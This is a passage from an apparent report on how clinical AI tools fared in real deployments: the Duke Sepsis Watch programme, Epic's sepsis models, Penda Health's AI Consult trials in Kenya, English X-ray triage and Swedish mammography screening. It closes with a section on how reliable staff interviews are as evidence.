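The nurses and physicians saw different evidence about the model. One nurse's confidence came partly from seeing flagged patients later arrive in the cardiac intensive care unit, where the model's successes would be easy to notice. The project team also gave the nurses data on the programme's performance. Physicians took the calls about patients who turned out to have something else, and several asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. Either group's trust in the model is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

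One physician had a more specific complaint, and was ready to bet that every order for blood cultures would bring a call from Sepsis Watch 60 minutes later. This is plausible, because the score updates hourly and the developers had deliberately included clinicians' actions among the model's inputs. Sendak and colleagues explain that the predictions were more accurate when the model included whether staff had taken a measurement or given a medicine. But if the score rises because a doctor suspects an infection, that doctor learns little from it. The call might still be useful, since the same physician admitted to ordering cultures without being worried enough to start the full bundle. Duke could check the complaint by counting how many red cards appeared within an hour or so of a culture order.

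Physicians also disliked the interruptions. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it contained no new information. After hanging up, the physician still had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the message on. Even so, physicians said they paid attention to a human caller but often ignored pop-ups.

Several thought that Sepsis Watch belonged somewhere else, such as in a small community hospital or with doctors still in training. One said that in their own department, "all we think about all the time is sepsis". The hospital's figures don't entirely support this confidence. Before launch, 38% of emergency patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics within three hours, though a doctor may recognise sepsis and still be slow to treat it. Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that some staff didn't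 believe Duke had a problem with sepsis deaths, and that doctors were more occupied with emergencies such as broken bones and severe mental illness.

Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design the programme, and three of those four were nurses, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Five of the paper's authors are named as inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company, although they hold no shares in the company. Department leaders sent the invitations to take part. All this gives some reason to discount the praise, but it makes the complaints more convincing, because people made them anyway.

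### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the same programme for the research institute Data & Society. Their 2020 report, *Repairing Innovation*, uses the term *repair work* for mending the routines and relationships that a new technology disrupts. The rapid response nurses did most of this work.

Elish, an anthropologist, started her fieldwork before the launch. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of watching staff at work. By the time Sendak and colleagues described the fieldwork, it had grown to 27 interviews with clinicians, technical staff and administrators, and more than 30 hours of observation. Data & Society paid for its research with outside grants, but Elish also wrote papers with the developers, so she was not a complete outsider.

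The procedure reversed the usual hierarchy, because nurses had to call senior physicians, often people they had never met, about patients they had never seen. Hao reports that one nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" In the early weeks, some physicians asked who the nurse was. Some feared they could be sued for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

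The nurses worked out ways to make the calls go better. They avoided ringing just before a shift change and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They grouped patients by area of the department, so that one call could cover several. Before dialling, they read the patient's chart. One nurse described starting a call by mentioning the patient's cough and the antibiotics already given, then asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?" This showed the physician that the nurse had prepared, and it left the diagnosis to the physician.

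Sandhu and colleagues describe reading the chart as part of the procedure, but according to Sendak and colleagues, the designers had not planned this step. The nurses added it because they couldn't answer physicians' questions from a coloured card alone. A staffing estimate based on the original plan would have left out the time they spent reading charts.

These tactics may also have left physicians less time to act, because a red card is a warning about the next four hours. Hao reports that the nurses decided to make only one call a day about several high-risk patients. If they did this consistently, many warnings would have expired before anyone passed them on. Sandhu and colleagues describe grouped calls without a daily limit, but also say that nurses sometimes held back a call until more information appeared in the chart. One nurse said that reaching a physician who was busy resuscitating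 somebody could take an hour or two.

An interviewer who hears about a workaround like this should ask how long it makes the patient wait. Duke could have checked the answer against its weekly reports, which gave the median time a card stayed on the first list before a nurse moved it.

The nurses were also careful not to overstep. "I don't try to argue with them," one said of the physicians, noting that only the physicians could see the patient. This is reasonable, but it means a hospital can't rely on the call to overturn a wrong decision. The call only reminds a physician to consider sepsis.

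### Three assumptions, and when people noticed them

The procedure worked only if a correct score led to treatment. Because earlier pop-ups had failed, the developers never believed that an alert alone would be enough, but they still misjudged how the message would reach the bedside nurse. When a patient's treatment was incomplete, the rapid response nurse at first rang the charge nurse, who managed arrivals and was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. After launch, the team had the rapid response nurse ring the bedside nurse directly. It also added a feature to the patient record that showed which doctor to ring about each patient.

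The plan also assumed that a phoned warning would have the same effect whoever gave it. Elish's early interviews contained hints that it would not. Physicians worried about losing their autonomy, and one advised against even using the term "machine learning" with doctors. In response, the team kept the term "artificial intelligence" out of its presentations. It also spent nearly a dozen hours a week in the month before launch building relationships between the departments, but physicians were still confused about the calls when they came.

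Finally, the procedure required a nurse to pass on a prediction that nobody could explain. The developers had given explanations a low priority because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever its cause. That is a good argument once a physician has decided to treat, but a physician who is still deciding will naturally ask the nurse why the model flagged this patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, told WIRED that she "wouldn't have a good answer".

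Staff formed their own theories about how the system worked, as the county workers did with the housing tool. The WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a nurse who thought the system searched the record for keywords, which it doesn't. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, found such misunderstandings more concerning than he had expected, and his team changed the training and documentation.

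Physicians had also raised this problem before launch, telling Elish that nurses might have to interpret the tool in ways nobody had trained them for. So the early interviews found the right areas of concern, but only in general terms. Most of the details that someone could act on, such as which nurse to call or what a physician would ask, emerged after the system was running.

Some of those details could probably have come out earlier. Duke ran the model silently on live data for three months before launch. The first four people with access were clinical experts who had helped design the system and were the least likely to be puzzled by it. The team could also have given an ordinary nurse and an ordinary physician a red card from the previous day and listened to them discuss it by telephone, and the physician would probably have asked "Why?" within a minute.

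The interviews after launch led to improvements. Nurses no longer had to call about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment, which probably removed some of the calls that gave physicians no new information. The app also gave nurses more space for comments and made graphs of the risk score less prominent.

### A model that made poor predictions

Most of the trouble at Duke was in how people interacted with the model, but a competing sepsis model had a more basic fault. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released that model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published the results of testing it at the University of Michigan.

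Researchers often summarise such a model by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Sepsis Watch scored 0.94 on six months of Duke emergency visits. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, gives the Michigan result as 0.63, with about 109 alerts for each true case. Tactful phone calls would not make up for that many false alerts.

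Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

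Wong and colleagues suggest that the original did badly partly because its inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor has already prescribed them, an alert comes too late to help much. This resembles the Duke physician's complaint about blood cultures, so the same design choice can look like a problem with the model or with the workflow, depending on who describes it. The researchers therefore also tested the new version using only its scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

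Even with the improved model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeats. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same version had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A salesperson would quote the higher AUC, but the lower one may be closer to what nurses experience.

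The model's performance also depends on local conditions. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At Michigan, the model could not reliably score 30% of sepsis cases before they began, because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. A buyer could ask the person who set up the model, "Where did our threshold come from?" and ask emergency nurses, "How soon do you usually get the first blood count back?"

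The red cards at Duke were correct about as often as the new Epic alerts. This comparison is rough because the studies define sepsis and count alerts differently, but it suggests that unusually reliable alerts were not the reason Sepsis Watch succeeded with staff. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals using the new Epic model have bedside nurses screen alerts or discuss them in team meetings, so someone still needs to do what the Duke nurses did, even with a better model. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new Epic model, and more than 100 still used the first version.

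### Did patients do better?

Hao writes that Sepsis Watch dramatically reduced deaths, but attributes the claim to anecdotes from Duke's managers and clinicians. The formal trial, which ran until July 2019, compared care before and after the launch. Its main measure was completion of the bundle. Sendak told The Batch, an AI newsletter, that the system had significantly improved response times in the trial, but the newsletter gives no figures. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with better completion of the bundle, but the percentages it quotes are the ones Duke recorded before launch.

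The predictions and the phone calls started on the same day, along with new training and weekly reports to staff, so even a large improvement would not show that the model caused it. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about becoming more vigilant while "just waiting for their call". A hospital could test the model's contribution by having nurses make the same calls about patients chosen by an older, simpler score.

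The evidence is somewhat better for another model, COMPOSER, at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced it. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported telling the doctor of their concern. Nurses may have been more likely to speak up about obvious cases, so telling the doctor was not necessarily why treatment came sooner. Wong and colleagues measured the second Epic model's predictions but did not assess whether patients benefited.

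Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two of its community hospitals in June 2019. Researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 visits at another health system, Summa Health, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes its performance across health systems as strong. A hospital that bought the model on this evidence would still need someone to make the calls.

### Telling a bad model from a bad fit

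When a warning system disappoints, its owner needs to know whether to replace the model or change the work around it, and a simple calculation can help. An alert speeds up a patient's treatment only if four steps succeed in turn. Each step has a success rate among the patients who reach it. Multiplying the four rates, *s* × *n* × *c* × *a*, gives the share of all sepsis patients treated sooner because of the alerts.

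| Step | What can go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| *s*: the model flags the patient | Poor predictions, or a threshold from another hospital | Compare past scores with what happened to the patients |
| *n*: the doctor has not yet started treatment | The score rises because of the doctor's own orders | Compare the times of alerts and orders |
| *c*: the warning reaches the doctor in time | The nurse holds back a call, or the doctor can't come to the phone | Ask the nurses, then compare card and call times |
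| *a*: the doctor acts on it | The doctor doesn't know the caller or gets no reason for the alert | Interview both of them, then read the treatment records |

Suppose the rates are 80%, 50%, 80% and 70% (these numbers are invented). The alerts then speed up treatment for about 22% of sepsis patients. A model that flagged every sepsis patient would raise this to 28%, if the other rates stayed the same. Keeping the existing model but raising the last two rates to 90% would raise it to about 32%. But if the model flagged only 30% of sepsis patients, the total could not exceed 15%, even if every call got through and every doctor acted on it.

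A hospital can and should estimate the first two rates from its records before anyone makes a call, because good teamwork can't make up for a model that flags the wrong patients. The last two rates depend on nurses and doctors, and the hospital may not be able to tell from its records alone why one is low. At Duke, a log could have shown that a nurse waited 90 minutes before phoning, but someone had to ask the nurse why, and learned that the physicians were about to change shifts.

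## How much do front-line staff matter in other clinical deployments?

At Duke, a sepsis score led to treatment only if a nurse called a doctor and the doctor listened. One hospital is weak evidence that front-line staff determine whether medical AI works in general. That claim would be more convincing if the same model did well with one group of staff and badly with another, and less convincing if willing staff used a reasonable model and patients were no better off. Recent deployments in Kenya, England, Canada and Sweden provide evidence both for and against it.

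### Checking clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. In February 2024, Penda gave these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that used a general-purpose language model to comment on visit notes when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of 100 cases from this period. Penda's reviewers gave 85 of the comments 4 or 5 points out of 5 and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

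Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. It now checks the record whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning pops up for a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

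Testing with clinicians corrected several beliefs about how this would work. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. An early version showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming. Another early version required a fuller medical history than Penda's clinicians normally take.

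Other false assumptions went unnoticed in testing. In the first month of use, Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing up their visits late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. An interviewer could have discovered this beforehand by asking, "Where is the patient when you type in the prescription?"

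From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and outside doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing who had used the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. Judging from the published figures, the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

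Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. They also judged visits from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which may look better even if the care is the same. A clinic could avoid this problem by copying the design of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), in which on-site doctors at two Nigerian clinics examined the same patients before judging the plans. At Penda, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the Penda study and took part in the analysis.

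### Was it the tool or the coaching?

Penda trained clinicians before they started using AI Consult but did little in the first month to make sure they acted on its warnings. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For clinicians without access, the software ran invisibly and logged the warnings they would have received. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings made almost no difference at first.

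In March, respected staff at each Penda clinic began coaching their colleagues, and managers explained why the tool mattered. Penda also sent each clinician with access their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without it.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
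|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The benefit for treatment tripled after coaching began, but coaching may not be the reason. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to it. Every clinician with the tool was in the group that Penda coached, and nobody got coaching without the tool. Korom and colleagues call the later effect significantly greater, but the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. A rough calculation from those ranges suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for treatment about 7 times in 100. The benefit for choosing tests was slightly smaller after coaching began.

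The fall in the left-in-red rate is also less convincing because Penda was ranking clinicians on it, and a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by typing more. The outside doctors' ratings are better evidence because the clinicians weren't trying to improve them.

A cleaner experiment would compare four groups: clinicians with only the tool, only coaching, both, or neither. Penda could have run it, because the invisible warnings would have given coaches the same figures for clinicians who never saw a warning. Without such an experiment, the fairest reading is that follow-up and engineering together got clinicians to act more often on a tool that many had disregarded. Even then, the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again towards the end. They would be the most useful people to interview, though probably also the hardest to recruit as volunteers.

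### A randomised trial without added incentives

Four days after that rollout ended, a trial designed to measure patient outcomes began in the same clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and added no incentives to follow its advice.

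The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or coming to harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

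It could also have missed rare cases in which the tool mattered a great deal. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that one child "would have just gone home" if AI Consult hadn't double-checked her work. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. A few such children among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would barely change the average.

Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings from the trial. They judged the advice mostly or fully safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they followed at least 723 of the 918 sound recommendations only partly or not at all. The reviewers thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases.

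This is some of the best evidence that staff can limit what a model achieves. The trial used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, but a better model could improve only the small share of the advice that was poor. Making clinicians more likely to follow good advice would affect far more visits. It is still unknown whether patients would then recover more often, since many get better whatever the clinician does.

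The trial doesn't settle the question about coaching either. Reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, even though nobody had added incentives. But some clinicians in the trial had presumably used AI Consult or received coaching a few weeks earlier. If they included some in the group without the tool, the two groups would be more alike than in a clinic new to AI.

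### Faster X-ray reports, the same wait for a scan

Researchers in England interviewed radiology staff about a tool while a randomised trial was measuring its effects, so the staff's expectations can be compared with the results. The tool marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays and moves worrying images to the front of the queue. The aim was to get patients with possible lung cancer a same-day CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail.

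*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) is based on visits to five hospital sites, 11 interviews before the tool arrived and 23 afterwards. The paper does not label quotations by stage, so readers cannot trace how opinions changed. The interviews ended in January 2024, but the trial continued collecting X-rays until December 2024. Anything staff said about faster diagnosis was therefore a prediction, even if they were already using the tool.

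Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report the trial's results for 93,326 X-rays. The software moved urgent images up the queue on randomly chosen days. Staff could see its marks every day, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering the queue.

| What staff expected | What the trial found |
|---|---|
| Faster X-ray reports would help little without free CT scanners. | The median wait for a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. |
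| Departments that already offered same-day scans would gain less than others. | No hospital had a significant gain. |
| False alarms would lead to more CT scans. | The trial could not test this, because staff saw the marks on all days. |
| Staff would play safe by going along with a flag they doubted. | They did not always do so. In 53 of 558 cancers, the software flagged an X-ray that staff reported as normal. |

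The first and most important expectation turned out to be right. Patients waited a median of 44 days for a lung cancer diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, not a significant difference. One radiologist had compared adding same-day scans to squeezing a balloon and asked, "if we're doing those now, what are we not doing?" Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray, split almost evenly between days with prioritisation and days without.

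Someone could have predicted this without interviews. The usual wait for a chest CT in England was about 15 days in April 2025, so saving 13 hours on the report could not shorten the whole process much. But the trial's planners had reason for optimism. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight for a scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, without AI prioritisation. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* stresses that the later trial left the usual care pathway unchanged.

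Stavropoulou and colleagues also had to choose which remarks to quote. Their paper came out in the same month as the trial results, and several of the trial's researchers co-wrote it, so hindsight could have shaped the choice. Three social scientists who weren't involved in the trial did the analysis, which reduces that risk. Staff at two hospitals that had withdrawn from the deployment might have made harsher predictions, but the study's ethics approval did not cover interviews there.

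This case counts against the idea that front-line staff decide whether a model works. Staff were mostly positive about the tool, and IT staff at one hospital found it fairly easy to connect. Reports came sooner, but patients then waited for a scanner. Staff did know about this obstacle, however, and people can be worth interviewing about a problem even if they have no power to fix it.

Others were more hopeful. In November 2024, when the trial had randomised nearly 72,000 X-rays, Carey covered it under the headline *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*. In a UK government announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the head of a lung cancer charity credits such tools with "faster X-ray reporting and diagnosis". The trial supports the claim about faster reporting. The tools might still help in other ways, such as catching cancers that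 a tired radiologist would miss. The 53 cancers whose X-rays staff reported as normal took a median of 106 days to diagnose, compared with 38 days when staff and software both found the X-ray abnormal. The flags may not all have pointed to the cancer, but some patients might have been diagnosed earlier if staff had taken the flag more seriously.

### Obstacles that doctors and nurses can't remove

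CAIDX, a European project to help hospitals adopt diagnostic AI, studied why many tools never reach a trial. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including doctors, managers, lawyers, IT staff and developers. The table groups the obstacles they described by where each mainly lay.

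| Where the obstacle lay | What people described |
|---|---|
| Clinical staff | Most had only a basic understanding of AI. Some doctors skipped the training that a tool needed, such as adapting speech recognition to their own voice. |
| Management | Hospitals kept doctors out of early planning to protect their time, then got products that missed everyday needs. |
| IT | Patient data sat in several systems that didn't connect with each other or with the new tool. |
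| Procurement | People in the same hospital had different ideas of how buying a tool worked. It often took many months, sometimes more than a year. |
| Law | Hospitals interpreted the same data-protection rules differently, and doctors weren't sure what they were allowed to test. |
| Money | Some tools cost too much, and payment systems did not always reward preventing illness. |

Most of these problems are beyond the control of a nurse or radiographer. Even when clinical staff seem reluctant, the cause can lie elsewhere. One radiologist sometimes felt that a new application wasn't worth trying, however appealing the idea, because the price ruled it out and trying it would waste working time. A manager who heard only that "the radiologists aren't interested" might order more training when the problem was the price.

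CAIDX also shows how organisations end up interviewing the wrong people. A company director complained that invitations to discuss AI usually brought the head physician or a researcher, because they had the time. The director wanted to hear from people who would use the tool every day, such as emergency room staff.

The study doesn't show which obstacle matters most. Goerss and colleagues formally coded only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany. Teams in the other countries then compared the results with notes from their own interviews. Participants joined through word of mouth and professional contacts, so the sample probably favours people already interested in AI.

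An older inventory has a similar limit, in that a hospital can't use it to work out which barrier will stop its own project. *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* (Nair, Svedberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts findings from 38 published cases and 69 interviews under 12 headings. Some headings concern the people using the tool, such as training and staff support for the change, while others include finance, law, data and maintenance. The inventory includes a warning from health care leaders that a project can stall if its planners assume that staff want the change.

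*Beyond the pilot phase* (Patil and Stavropoulou, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people at 11 companies that had received public funding to try out AI in the NHS. The funding paid for pilots and brought the companies recognition, but they struggled afterwards because hospitals adopted tools piecemeal, the companies had misunderstood what the schemes were for, and the pilots hadn't produced the evidence that other buyers wanted. Companies have a motive to blame the system instead of their product, so interviewers should also ask hospitals that declined to continue why they did so.

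These studies mostly explain why hospitals don't adopt a tool, while the Kenyan and English trials address what happens once staff have it. Front-line staff may have little say over whether a hospital adopts a tool but a lot of influence over what happens afterwards, which could be why studies of "implementation" seem to conflict on how much staff matter.

### When software or procedure decided the outcome

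Some failures happen before staff see a result. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fetches medical images, runs AI models on them and displays the results. Six Canadian institutions have installed it, but the usage figures come only from the Montreal Heart Institute. There, models analyse X-ray videos of the heart's arteries, for example to estimate how well the heart is pumping.

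Some of the platform's problems were technical, and more enthusiasm from doctors couldn't have prevented them. In June and July 2026, the platform started 607 analyses and completed 515. The other 92 all failed because the platform had fetched a study that didn't contain the kind of images the model needed. Checks before release also found that some models lacked essential files, and that one model's label named the wrong type of scan. The same model could also give different results with a different version of a standard software library.

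Kadoury and colleagues, who built the platform, conclude that infrastructure, rather than accuracy, was usually the limit. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Clinicians rated about 15% of the reports, and 78% of those ratings were positive. Two-thirds of the 140 negative ratings were about the content of the result: 41 for a missed finding, 33 for a disputed measurement and 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. One model, which looks for weakness in the right side of the heart, was correct only 28% of the time when it reported a problem. In patients with one type of heart attack, it was barely better than chance.

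Clinicians also had to choose to look at the models' results. Over six months, the number of procedures for which they did so rose from about 50 a month to about 110 a month. At the rate the models were running in June and July, 110 a month would be fewer than half of all cases. The institute knows that the models ran on the rest, but clinicians may not have used those results.

A Swedish breast screening trial provides a strong contrast because it fixed in advance how radiologists would use the AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

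Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. These results are better than those Goerss and colleagues describe for AI in mammography generally, where detecting more cancers also brings more false alarms and extra work to check them.

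The Swedish radiologists received the software's result while doing a familiar task. Unlike the nurses at Duke, they didn't have to invent a way of using the software, and no nurse had to persuade a doctor to take the result seriously. But radiologists still read the images and decided which women to call back. The trial didn't compare keen radiologists with reluctant ones, or trained with untrained, so it can't show that such differences are unimportant. It does show that a good procedure can make a deployment depend less on persuasion and improvisation.

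### How staff affect the result

Front-line staff are only one influence on whether a clinical tool succeeds, since a shortage of scanners or a missing file can make a tool fail even when everyone likes it. The evidence suggests that staff affect the result in four ways.

Front-line staff supply the AI system's inputs. During the first Penda study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports. In three of these cases, AI Consult could not have helped, because nobody had entered the crucial detail or the patient had left before treatment was complete. The dark photos in the Thai eye clinics were a similar problem, though the nurses there had little control over the lighting. Interviewers should therefore ask staff what they enter in the record and what they leave out when they are busy.

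Front-line staff decide whether to act on the AI's advice. The 1,000 red warnings in the Kenyan trial are the most direct evidence, because reviewers could compare the advice with what clinicians did. A death in the earlier study shows why it matters to know the reason when staff don't act on a warning. AI Consult had generated several red warnings about a baby with low oxygen levels, recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not appear reliably at the time. Coaching might help in future cases if the clinician saw the warnings and dismissed them, but only an engineer could fix the problem if they never appeared.

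Front-line staff also pass results on, as the nurses did for Sepsis Watch. The English X-ray studies suggest that this helps only when the next person has the time and equipment to act on the results. Radiographers shortened the wait for a diagnosis when they could send patients straight to a scanner, but software that only produced an earlier report did not shorten it.

They also sometimes *notice errors*. Penda's clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to between 4% and 7% after Penda adjusted the tool. One complained that the tool objected to injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which studied the same tool, AI Consult, clinicians acted at least partly on more than half of the harmful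 recommendations. And some people don't think looking for errors is their job. A radiologist in the CAIDX study had no time to check the software and assumed that someone responsible had already checked "every icon that lands on my desktop".

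## How far can interview findings be trusted?

The CAIDX radiologist's admission about not checking the software is convincing because it made the speaker look bad. Most answers are harder to weigh. People forget, leave out what they do by habit, or have something to gain from a particular answer, and interviewers have their own expectations. A log or a second interview can easily correct some of these weaknesses. Fear is the hardest to correct for, because a frightened person and a person with nothing to report can give the same answer.

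### Memory, habit and motive

Memory is worst for decisions made long ago, as the housing pilot showed, and people who know how events turned out tend to describe the outcome as if it had been obvious. The best remedy is to interview the nurse soon after her shift and then check her account against the alarm log. She should give her account before she sees the log, or she may change it to match.

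People also leave things out through habit. A skilled nurse may omit the most important step because she no longer notices doing it, much as the nursing textbooks omitted how experienced nurses recognise bowel disease in newborn babies. The best remedy is to watch her work and then ask about it. An easier one is for the interviewer to repeat the task back as instructions for an agency nurse who starts tonight. The interviewee will probably interrupt to correct the instructions, adding details she hadn't thought to mention.

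Staff may also dislike a tool for reasons unrelated to safety. Physicians at Duke worried about their autonomy before they had received any calls about red cards. Others repeat worries they have picked up elsewhere. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) describes teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation. Some staff there worried most about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias and over-reliance. Their claims often mirrored opposing stories in the media.

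Asking interviewees for their most recent example helps to separate worries based on their work from worries based on the news. Interviewees may also have a motive for criticizing the system, but that doesn't make their claims false. If a nurse who hates the new alerts says that nobody opens them at night, the interviewer can check the log to see whether she is right. Even an objection that sounds selfish, such as "this is more work for us", can point to a safety problem if the system's safety depends on that work.

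### People who decline to be interviewed

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is a study of developers who build software around AI models trained by someone else. The researchers contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Seventeen agreed to an interview and 13 turned up. The researchers added five people from their own professional network.

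Refusals can leave the true answer very uncertain. Suppose the invented hospital invites 40 nurses, 20 agree, and 16 of those 20 (80%) say they can see the alert screen from where they work. The true figure for all 40 is 90% if every nurse who declined can see it too, but 40% if none of them can. With 13 people out of 667, the true figure could be almost anything.

These are extreme cases, and the truth is probably nearer the middle. Still, the nurses who decline may well be the busiest, and so the most likely to miss an alert. The hospital can narrow the range by choosing people from the rota, interviewing them in paid time, and asking one question of anyone who declines, such as "Where were you when the last alarm went off?" Even five short answers from the 20 who declined would be more useful than five more long interviews with volunteers.

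### Interviewers who hear what they expect

Gao and colleagues opened their interviews with a broad question about "AI safety", but they wanted to hear about technical failures that cause direct harm. When a developer began talking about carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewer steered the conversation back to such failures. This was reasonable for their purpose, and they report it openly, but it means their findings can't show how much developers worry about the topics the interviewer cut short.

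They also left two of the 18 interviews out of the analysis because the answers weren't useful. But an unhelpful interview can be a finding too. The hospital should want to know if the person who maintains the alert software can't name any way it might fail.

Findings also depend on how researchers interpret the interviews. In the pilots by Kim and colleagues, two people coded three transcripts separately and largely agreed, then one person coded the rest. The same team designed the method, carried out the interviews and judged whether the method worked, and people who have spent months on an interview protocol will be inclined to see it succeed. The team fairly calls its evidence exploratory.

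Before the first interview, the interviewer can write down what they expect to hear and which answer would prove them wrong. Someone who hasn't seen that note then reads a few transcripts and lists the beliefs the interviewees express. Where this list differs from the note, the interviewer goes back to the recording.

### What developers worry about and what goes wrong

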